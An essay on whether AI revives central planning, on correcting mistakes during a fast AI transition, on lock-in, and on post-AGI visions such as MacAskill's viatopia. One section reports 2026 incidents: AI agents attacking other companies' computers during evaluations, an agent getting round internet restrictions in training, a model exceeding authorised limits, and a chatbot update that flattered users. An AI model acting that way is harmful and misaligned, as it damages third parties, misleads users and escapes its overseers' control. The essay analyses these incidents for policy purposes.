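Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, says that AI could not have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to missing data rather than randomness, since a singer's success depends on a huge number of facts and on people influencing one another's taste. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes another of his examples, a contest in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict how families with unmarried parents would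 fare. The teams had unusually rich data, but their predictions were poor. The contest took place in 2017, before today's large models, so it is weak evidence about what AI can predict in 2026.

Sunstein concedes that a powerful AI with enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities even in a complex system, and that these ranges may narrow as AI improves. For many purposes that would be enough. A ministry that builds concert halls can work from a rough estimate of how many people will go to concerts, without knowing whom they will want to hear. Record companies did not know who would become famous, so they signed many singers and dropped those who did not sell. A planner could do the same. Sunstein's argument is therefore stronger against detailed long-term plans than against planners who keep revising their plans.

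Other people will have AI too, which may make the planner's task harder. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that machines may increase the number of situations a plan has to cover. Suppose a planner makes electricity cheap at two in the morning because demand is usually low then. If a million households have AI agents that charge their cars at the cheapest hour, the cars may all start charging at once and overload the grid. Without these agents, customers would have changed their habits over months, and the planner would have had time to respond.

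AI agents will not necessarily make the whole economy less predictable, because software leaves records and agents built on the same model may behave more alike than people do. But a faster computer does not guarantee the planner better forecasts if everyone whose behavior she is forecasting can also compute faster.

The economist Lynne Kiesling thinks AI agents will move the knowledge problem to a new place without solving it. On her blog, Knowledge Problem, she describes a simulation by Imas and Krishnan in which everyone in a market used an AI agent. Congestion reduced welfare by 88 per cent, and the agents did not develop prices on their own. Once the researchers introduced prices, the market recovered most of the loss.

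The simulation suggests that even capable machines need prices to coordinate. Kiesling calls this a vindication of Hayek, but it supports only part of his view. Hayek also thought people had stumbled on the price system without designing it, whereas somebody had to design the one these agents used.

### What nobody knows until people choose

Hayek's fourth claim, that some knowledge exists only because people compete, holds up best. In an essay, the Cosmos Institute illustrates it with the Walkman, Sony's 1979 portable cassette player. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway because he had seen people carrying large stereos to the beach. The Institute argues that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

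Morita's idea for the Walkman started from something he had observed, and an AI system could notice the same thing and propose the same product. Davidson asks whether AI can be entrepreneurial and argues that it handles information but lacks the knowledge people gain by acting in a market. He wrote in 2024 that artificial general intelligence was mostly confined to science fiction, but an argument against planning should not depend on that remaining true. Even an advanced AI, like Morita, could not be sure the Walkman would sell until people had the chance to buy it.

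An AI planner would have a similar problem with investment. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* argues that models such as those behind chatbots learn from data that markets have produced, and that without competitive bidding they would have no information about what people would give up to get something. A planner could start with the last market prices, but those prices would soon be out of date, as Mises had said of any country that moved to socialism.

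Kiesling adds that people often discover what they want only after they see a result. Suppose a woman tells her AI agent to keep the heating bill as low as possible. She wakes up in a cold house and realises that she would pay £20 a month more to be warm. The planner could not have found this preference in her records, because she had not formed it yet. A good AI might have guessed it from what thousands of other customers did after their first cold night. But that guess would depend on choices those customers had already made, and for a new product there would be none.

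These arguments support real choices more than private ownership. People need to try rival products and pay for what they take, or nobody will learn what they would give up to get it. Lange's planning board would have let them do this with consumer goods, and an AI planner could also have rival systems run rival workshops. Boettke (2023) is probably right that computing power cannot replace competition as a means of discovery, but a planner could use competition too.

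### Knowing how and knowing what for

Acemoglu (2023) made two of these points earlier, in an article on AI and central planning. He stressed that Hayek was concerned with creating information as well as using it. He also thought AI might centralise information, because a large share of humanity could get it from the same model. He therefore recommended regulation to keep economies decentralised, although people have often cited Hayek against regulation.

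Acemoglu's main worry, however, was the power a planner with such a system would have. He argues that Stalin had enough information and caused the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s by using it to take as much grain as possible, not by miscalculating. On this view, a better computer would have helped Stalin find more grain.

Even a well-meaning planner needs to know which goals to pursue as well as how to reach them. Suppose an AI system predicts that merging two hospitals will save thirty lives a year and add an hour to 50,000 people's journeys to see a doctor. An accurate prediction would settle what the merger will do, but not whether the lives are worth the journeys or whether a town should lose the place where its children are born. In Berlin's terms, the planner could learn exactly how much liberty and equality each of several societies would have and still not know which to build.

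Someone who believes such questions have correct answers may expect a superintelligence to find those answers too. It might at least show people that some of their aims rest on mistakes. But citizens who did not follow its reasoning would have to take its answer on trust, and they could not check it against results the way they could check a forecast of hospital deaths.

A proposal by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They suggest that AI intermediaries could pay suppliers for the benefit people receive, instead of for hours or subscriptions. The Cosmos Institute objects that the system would have to turn each person's idea of a good life into something it can measure. A gym, for example, might earn more when its members get fitter. That would suit a man who joined to lose weight, but after a few months he may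 be going mainly to see his friends.

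## Can mistakes still be corrected during a fast transition to advanced AI?

A planner who knows too little can still do well if she notices and corrects her mistakes in time. Popper's case for piecemeal reform implies five conditions for learning this way, although he never listed them together.

1. Errors are small enough for a society to absorb.
2. People can trace a bad result to its cause, which usually means that they change only a few things at once.
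3. The results of one step arrive before the next step.
4. People can undo the step.
5. Critics can speak, and citizens can remove rulers who ignore them. Popper made removal without bloodshed the mark of a democracy.

A new unemployment insurance scheme meets these conditions fairly well. Failing to meet one of them need not be disastrous, since even a large error does little lasting harm if people can reverse it within a week. The danger is greatest when several conditions fail at once, which some people who study advanced AI expect to happen.

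### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because available computing power grows 2.5-fold and each system needs only a tenth as much of it as the year before. If AI systems one day do as much research as all human researchers together, and both trends continue, then a year later the AI half of the research effort will have grown 25-fold and the human half by 4 per cent, making the total about thirteen times as large.

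Progress may grow much less than research effort, because discoveries can get harder and some experiments take a fixed time. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an ideal trial of how diet affects life expectancy would take 70 years. He also said that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, do not share many of his views. The compressed decade is therefore far from certain, but possible enough to prepare for.

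To illustrate a fast transition, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. The Manhattan Project then begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within a day. The problem is that technology would speed up, but people would think no faster and elections would come no sooner. It would be as if technology kept its old pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

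Suppose a country makes one big decision about technology every ten years, and each decision takes five years to show its effects. The country always sees the result of one decision before it makes the next. If it decides every year instead, it will make four more decisions before it sees the result of the first. When something then goes wrong, any of the five may be to blame. Popper's planners had the same difficulty with their bread shortage.

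Some effects would arrive sooner. A fault in a program may appear within hours, but nobody can find out in a month how growing up with AI tutors affects people as adults. MacAskill hopes that AI advisers can help governments keep up, but he expects governments to adopt them more slowly than companies, partly because of privacy and procurement rules. When his interviewer asked whether Congress could sit around the clock, he doubted that this would be nearly enough.

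### Steps that nobody could undo

Lock-in occurs when some feature of society becomes practically impossible to change. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. Past regimes have ended because rulers died, their successors wanted something else, supporters lost faith or rivals defeated them. An institution run by AI could avoid all of these. It could store exact digital copies of its goals in many places, so that the goals outlived any person. Its AI systems could check one another and reset any that had drifted from those goals. If the institution was also much stronger than everyone else, no rival could overthrow it. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer.

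They do not predict that anyone will build such an institution. Somebody would first have to dominate the world, or most of the great powers would have to agree to it. The AI would also have to do reliably what its makers intended, and developers do not yet know how to guarantee that. AI systems that pursued goals of their own instead might be just as hard to remove.

A single country could lose the ability to remove its rulers much sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even a dictator needs people to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those people can desert him. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. A ruler with an army of obedient drones would not face that risk. He could also use AI to search huge amounts of surveillance data for dissenters.

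A government might automate its police piecemeal, one force at a time, find that crime fell each time, and be able to reverse any single step. By the end, though, it might employ hardly any officers who could refuse an order. A follower of Popper therefore has to ask not only whether each reform works but also what the whole series does to people's power to object.

### AI as a normal technology

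The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says that AI's effects will unfold "over decades". A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists some things that slow a technology down. Companies have to build products from it, change how their staff work and satisfy regulators.

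If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, hospitals and offices will adopt AI one at a time, and people can learn as they go. Their 2025 essay cites a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's tests, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Doctors could discover this and return to their own judgement.

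Slow adoption does not protect anyone from a terrorist who uses AI as soon as it is available. For such risks the two men recommend resilience, which means building many defences throughout society so that a failure does limited harm. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from most people, because nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say policymakers should be ready to react to effects that nobody foresaw instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". Popper would probably have agreed, since resilience keeps errors small even when nobody predicted them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want some of the same defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment against engineered diseases.

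AI developers have made a related case for gradual release. Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that releasing a series of increasingly capable systems gives people and governments time to adapt, and lets the company learn from its mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's chatbot flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The cause was harder to find because the update combined several changes that had each looked good in testing. OpenAI suspected that together they had produced the flattery. Some of its testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

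These arguments mostly apply once customers have a system. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories could not have prevented the harm, because the attack happened during an evaluation. Most of the usual delays also disappear when an AI company uses its own system to build the next one, because the company has no product to design and no customers to persuade.

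### What companies corrected in 2026

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the victim, Hugging Face, made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody had been hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

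According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another of its agents got round restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a much wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents in the summer. If so, OpenAI took considerably longer to react. OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October that, Reuters reported, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

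Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In August it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In November it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

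This record gives some support to the view that mistakes can still be corrected. The damage was limited, and a company can stop a training run far more easily than a government can give back collectivised farms. But OpenAI had another serious incident 23 days after it restarted its largest run. Its August measures had either failed to address a cause or come too late to remove it.

The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and restart. Their employees could embarrass them by objecting, but could not order a pause. Some objected in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to which Amodei's essay links. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the resignation helped bring worries about safety into the mainstream.

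Amodei proposed three steps in September: placing independent evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by late November, but the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

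President Trump first rejected a slowdown. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. It came quickly, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei now says self-regulation is not enough.

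### Is a slowdown piecemeal or sweeping?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for the leading AI companies. Among other things, it would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days for now and may lengthen the wait later.

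The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how long a wait is enough. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July attack to find that its agents were probably responsible, so a 14-day wait would have been enough. Anthropic disclosed its earliest break-ins only after three or four months, longer than even a 90-day wait. Governments would need more time than that. If progress became ten times faster, a six-week delay would postpone more than a year's worth of change at today's speed, but a parliament would still have only six extra weeks to discuss it.

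A waiting period of this kind is piecemeal by the standards that fit Popper's own examples. It changes one practice in a handful of companies, legislators can adjust or repeal it, and officials can count the faults it uncovers. A worldwide halt would be far more sweeping, because governments would have to track advanced chips and inspect data centres in countries that distrust one another. An authority strong enough to do this might be as hard to disband as Popper's international police force. The ban on superintelligence proposed by two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, is harder to classify. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the ban as permanent, but a later Congress could repeal it, and its wider effects would depend on how the government enforced it.

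Letting AI systems build their successors at full speed would not be piecemeal either. It would change many things at once for people who had no say in it, and they might be unable to undo the changes. Popper's method therefore gives no special reason to keep whatever speed the industry has reached.

Delay also does irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because it would delay benefits such as cures and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. Citizens might then be even less able to remove whoever controlled the technology. A follower of Popper should therefore want each delay to be as short as the evidence allows and to be reviewed regularly.

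She should also be wary of Elon Musk's suggestion that companies could continue research but withhold new capabilities from the public. This would protect the public from some faults, but it would leave the most capable systems inside the companies, where outsiders are least likely to find problems. Evaluators need real access, and a regulator needs the power to stop a training run, which Amodei's proposed law would provide.

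Other measures would help keep later steps reversible. A hospital or ministry that adopts AI can keep its old system running, and retain enough trained staff to return to it, until the results are clear. Armies and police forces can keep enough human officers that a refusal to follow orders would still matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres across several democratic countries so that no single government or company controls them all. They also expect AI to let governments bind themselves to treaties that machines enforce indefinitely, even if every party comes to regret them. A follower of Popper should refuse such treaties, including one meant to slow AI, and put an expiry date in any agreement she signs.

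## Can the future after AGI be planned without a blueprint?

A government that keeps its mistakes reversible still has to decide which changes to make. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks neither a blueprint nor piecemeal reform is a good enough guide for a society about to build superintelligence. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research institute where he works, he suggests aiming for a waystation, an intermediate state, instead.

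### A waystation instead of a destination

MacAskill rejects utopianism because of its record. Even apart from the atrocities, people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. He expects later generations to find equally obvious mistakes in any ideal that people design today. He told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

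MacAskill finds piecemeal engineering insufficient because people will face many huge problems at once and need a way to rank them. If faster progress in AI would bring cures sooner but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship, he fears that a piecemeal reformer would choose the cures, because the suffering of the sick is easy to see. In a February 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin objected that the risk of AI soon killing everyone is also a near-term problem. MacAskill replied that such a risk is harder to evaluate, and that the piecemeal approach provides no way to judge which problem matters more.

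This is a little unfair to Popper, who did rank evils by how much people suffer from them. He would also have worried about a permanent dictatorship, because his method depends on citizens being able to remove their rulers. But he gave little advice on how to weigh a small chance of disaster against deaths that are certain.

MacAskill's alternative is viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers climb to before they choose a route. To say what it would contain, he borrows from Rawls the idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds some conditions that would help a society choose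 its course:

- A wide variety of futures remains possible.
- People are able and willing to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments win out over time.
- Collective decisions help people realise what they value.
- Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill calls the list provisional. When Wiblin asked whether the idea was vacuous, MacAskill conceded that it was mainly a framework for organising thought, but said it still led to different advice. A utopian might build an AI with utilitarian values and hand the world over to it. A piecemeal reformer might rush towards the cures. Someone aiming at viatopia would avoid either course if it risked locking society into a bad future.

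But the list does not rank its items, which is the same weakness MacAskill finds in piecemeal reform. A government that speeds up AI, for example, may gain abundance but lose safety. Rawls ranked basic liberties above wealth, but MacAskill's essay has no similar ranking. Most of his practical advice comes from a separate rule, that avoiding a bad lock-in can matter more than getting benefits early. A follower of Popper could adopt that rule without accepting the rest of MacAskill's argument.

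### Does a waystation require less knowledge?

The essay also appeared as *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) on the forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. David Mathers objected there, asking why people would be any better at describing viatopia if they are bad at describing utopia.

The best argument that people can plan without a blueprint is that some things are useful for almost any purpose. Parents don't need to know whether a child will become a lawyer or a clarinettist to know that she should learn to read. People can also check progress on some items on MacAskill's list fairly soon, for example by seeing whether epidemics are becoming rarer.

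It is much harder to know whether a society is on track for a near-best future. In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". An outcome is a society's whole history, and a best feasible one is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Suppose such an outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A society with a 55 per cent chance of a best feasible outcome and a 45 per cent chance of extinction has an expected value of 55, so it counts as a viatopia. A society certain to reach a future worth 45 does not, although most people would surely prefer to live in it.

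MacAskill offers another definition for people who doubt that value comes in such amounts, in which a viatopia has a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This excludes the gamble, but somebody still has to estimate the chances, and Gaus's doubts about judging distant societies apply fully to those estimates. A government could use the list of goods as a guide, but it could not tell whether it had met either definition.

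### The long reflection

One proposal for viatopia is the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted earlier. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then put off irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, until people had worked out what is really valuable. MacAskill once imagined 10 billion people debating this for 10,000 years. He now thinks the period could be short, because superintelligence could do much of the thinking.

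The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that such a pause would need a stifling world authority. Big changes usually come from many small choices, which can add up within a few decades to something extremely hard to reverse. Nobody decided to rebuild the world's cities around the car, for example, but undoing that change would be very expensive. To prevent all such changes for centuries, an authority would have to control far more than nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses. Hanson also expects that people who grew up in this static world would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

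In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter replies that the long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another answers that if a change counts as reversible however hard it is to reverse, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. Both points seem right. A ban that narrow would not need a world government controlling daily life, but it would make the long reflection much like ordinary history with a few prohibitions.

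Even a few prohibitions could be hard to maintain. A third commenter doubts that people would pay for research on Alzheimer's disease and then forbid any treatment that prolonged life beyond 120 until philosophers had settled whether such long lives were desirable. Others accept that the long reflection sounds dystopian but think the alternatives, such as destruction by AI, are worse. That is a good reason to choose the long reflection only if no milder measure would prevent those outcomes.

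The order of events is also a problem, as Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Countries might have to create a world government to remove the danger of nuclear war, but they were supposed to postpone such decisions until they had reflected. Once the reflection began, any group that stood to gain by settling the galaxy first would be tempted to break the agreement to wait, and the more people expected this, the less reason they would have to wait themselves. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop such groups.

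He also asks why hundreds of generations should give up benefits for descendants they will never meet. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, whom Berlin greatly admired: "A goal which is infinitely remote is no goal, only a deception".

People could also reflect before each important step instead of during one long pause. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, attributes this idea to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. It is closer to Popper's method and avoids most of Hanson's objection, because nobody has to stop the world from changing. But rivals in a hurry may skip the reflection.

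### Does "near-best" assume a ranking?

Calling a future near-best requires comparing it with the best one. Berlin denied that all good societies can be ranked on one scale. In the earlier example of four societies, A had more liberty, D had more equality, and neither was better. If possible futures are like that, "half as good as the best" has no clear meaning.

A pluralist could still use a weaker version of MacAskill's idea, in which a society is on track if it is heading for a future that no available alternative beats on every value. A, B and D would pass, and C would fail. Berlin could probably have accepted this aim, but it is far less demanding than MacAskill's, because MacAskill thinks the best future may be a narrow target that people could miss even after ending poverty, disease and dictatorship.

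MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that after careful reflection large groups might converge on the same moral view, or all 8 billion people might end up with different ones. He puts more hope in compromise than in agreement. Suppose some people care mostly about the earth and their own neighbourhood, while others want as many happy lives as possible anywhere in the universe. The first group could look after the earth while the second settled distant stars, and each might get 99.99 per cent of what it wanted.

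This reply to Berlin works well when people want different things, but badly when they want the same resources. MacAskill imagines two kinds of utilitarian who disagree about what happiness is. If they divide the universe equally, each gets half of what it wants. They can do better only by creating lives that both consider more than half as good as their own ideal, and he guesses that such lives usually would not exist.

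Trade also rewards threats. Someone could plan the cruellest possible factory farm so that people who care about animals would pay him not to build it. MacAskill calls this kind of extortion his biggest worry about the approach.

MacAskill's hope that better arguments will win has a similar problem. Wei Dai, a commenter on the forum, points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks settling this would take a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy should work, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. Berlin would have expected some disagreements to remain even then.

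In a later essay, "The Saturation View" (April 2026), MacAskill argues that variety is valuable in itself. A second copy of a happy life adds less value than the first, so the best future contains many kinds of life instead of many copies of one. This comes closer to Berlin's picture of a good world, but it still measures every future on a single scale, with variety counted as part of the total.

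### Who would protect the arrangements?

MacAskill wants to keep many futures open and also to make viatopia's institutions hard to overturn. These aims conflict if a later generation wants a future that the institutions rule out. He answers by citing the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, where a few dozen men agreed mainly on procedures. They entrenched a system that allowed debate and change, which is different from entrenching one family's rule.

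The example also shows how much a procedure can decide. The delegates barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. They also gave every state two senators and provided that no state could lose its equal vote without its consent. California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming and the same number of senators, and its voters have almost no way to change this. A viatopian constitution written in a hurry could bind people to similar rules for much longer.

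Someone also has to enforce such a constitution. Some people who fear extinction would prefer one powerful authority that could guide the world through the dangerous period. MacAskill wants power widely spread, because any single ruler would probably hold the wrong moral view, and because the people who win supreme power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, tend to be terrible. Mathers complained that MacAskill's essay had not mentioned this.

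Yet MacAskill has also worked on plans for several countries to build superintelligence together, which might require them to suppress competing projects. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he admits "a huge tension" between such a project and dispersed power, but defends it as safer than a project run by the United States alone. If each of five democracies had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship, the chance of all five doing so would be 1 in 3,125. The real chance would be higher because every member would have access to the same technology for controlling its citizens, but the coalition would still be safer than one country.

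*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of such proposals, asks who would decide that the period of reflection was over. If the people in charge decide, they have a reason to say it isn't over. A fixed date would prevent this, but might come before people were ready. Alternatively, the institutions could have to win renewed consent at regular intervals. MacAskill could accept this without giving up much, because he wants the institutions to be hard to overturn, and citizens could still replace such institutions slowly.

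### What could people inherit?

Arel asks, as Burke would have, why anyone needs a new kind of society at all when we could keep liberal democracy and add safeguards against the worst catastrophes. He answers that existing institutions were not made for explosive growth, and that AI could greatly strengthen whatever they already control badly, such as addictive products or organisations that seek power for its own sake. He still calls the present system a sturdy base and allows that most or even all of it may remain, though he also thinks a new global system may be desirable.

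No society has lived with superintelligence, so the age of an institution is weaker evidence than usual that it will work. Courts that can restrain a minister today may be unable to restrain one whose machines never disobey. But people have much experience with rulers who refuse to leave, officials who lie and allies who break agreements. Elections, independent judges and a free press are responses to those problems, and people have tried the alternatives. A designer of viatopia would do well to start from these institutions and explain each departure. Liberal democracies already try to protect much of what is on MacAskill's list, including free debate and trade.

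### Markets, selection and separate communities

Simon, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, would leave the outcome largely to markets. Governments would prevent any one company or AI system from dominating, tax activities that harm other people, and otherwise not intervene. He relies on economic theorems which, he says, imply that markets without these two problems maximise social welfare.

Toby Ord replied that the theorems prove much less. The first shows only that nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. A world where one person owns everything and 8 billion are miserable can meet that condition, because helping them would leave the owner worse off. Markets can also lead to the best outcome, but only after wealth is suitably redistributed, perhaps radically. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential. His proposal is the kind of modest, familiar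 reform Burke favored, but it leaves open who could make the owners of superintelligence pay the tax.

Simon also suggests encouraging many kinds of civilisation and making those with happier members grow faster. Otherwise, competition would favour whatever spreads. Among societies settling the galaxy, those that sent out the most ships would win, even if their people were wretched. Whoever designed the competition would therefore have to know what welfare is and be strong enough to punish societies that cheated, so the objections about knowledge and coercion apply here too.

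Many people in this debate favour separate communities under a minimal common framework, as Nozick did. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, describes how AI could undermine such an arrangement. If borders are open, one culture might use personalised propaganda to absorb all the others. Communities could protect themselves by using AI to screen everything that comes in, but their members might then never hear of another way to live. A government might even design people who do not want to leave. Ramsahoye wants partly open borders that let people and ideas move but prevent one culture from taking over the rest.

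Somebody would have to decide how open that is, and strict and open communities would disagree. *Mapping Positive Visions* adds that a right to leave requires an enforcer stronger than any community, and that nobody can leave the enforcer's territory. Existing states also have power over the communities within them, but their citizens can at least move abroad.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a good future would be like without proposing how to reach it. He assumes that advanced technology and successful politics have made work unnecessary. Bostrom points out that much leisure would lose its practical purpose too. People would not need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to choose presents if a machine knew their friends' tastes better than they did.

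He then considers what could still give a life meaning. People might set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games. For example, someone who wants to climb a mountain on foot can't achieve that by sending a robot. Some purposes may also depend on who fulfils them, as when someone wants to hear from a particular friend.

Since Bostrom recommends no programme, the coercion objection hardly applies to him, and his readers are free to reject any part of the picture. His questions are still useful to planners. MacAskill puts material abundance first on his list, and Bostrom gives reasons to ask what people might lose when they get it. Berlin had noticed that the people in most imagined utopias have nothing left to want. Bostrom treats this as a problem they would have to solve.

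### Is longtermism the old excuse?

MacAskill is a leading longtermist, and critics have accused longtermists of reasoning like the utopians who excused present harm for the sake of a perfect future. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made this charge in *Against Longtermism* (2021). Torres argues that some longtermists combine a vision of trillions of happy people spread across space with the belief that larger numbers matter more. On that view, almost any present suffering looks small. Torres fears that someone who accepts this view could justify violence to protect that future, as followers of earlier utopias did.

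Peter Singer, a utilitarian who agrees that human extinction would be terrible, gave a more limited warning in *The Hinge of History* (2021). He recalled that Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. He pointed out that Marx had not foreseen what a regime would do in his name, though he did not suggest that any living longtermist would approve of atrocities. Singer advised people who want to reduce extinction risk to prefer measures that also help those alive now and in the near future.

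Longtermists reply that concern for future people does not justify violating anyone's rights. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that attempts to do good by harmful means usually turn out badly, and that nobody should be certain that only consequences matter. Someone who thinks some acts might be wrong whatever their consequences has a reason not to commit them. Longtermists add that their usual projects, such as watching for asteroids or preparing for epidemics, violate nobody's rights.

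Moral uncertainty does not by itself rule out killing innocent people for the sake of a large future. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that only consequences matter and 10 per cent sure that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. If she weights the stakes on each view by her confidence in it and adds them up, a future with enough people in it will outweigh her doubts, just as it outweighed the labour camps in the earlier calculation. She avoids this only if she treats the ban on killing as a constraint rather than as a value in the sum. MacAskill's saturation view would help a little, because it limits how much value additional lives can add, but the limit might still be very high.

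In 2023 a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had funded many longtermist projects, of stealing billions of dollars from his customers. His case shows that a professed concern for the future is no reason to trust someone with other people's money or with power. It is poor evidence that longtermism causes crime, since people steal for ordinary reasons too.

Singer's advice meets the conditions for Popper's method because people alive now can report whether a measure is helping them. Better defences against epidemics and treaties that make war less likely pass this test, but a ban on life-extending medicine that lasted for centuries while philosophers debated would not.
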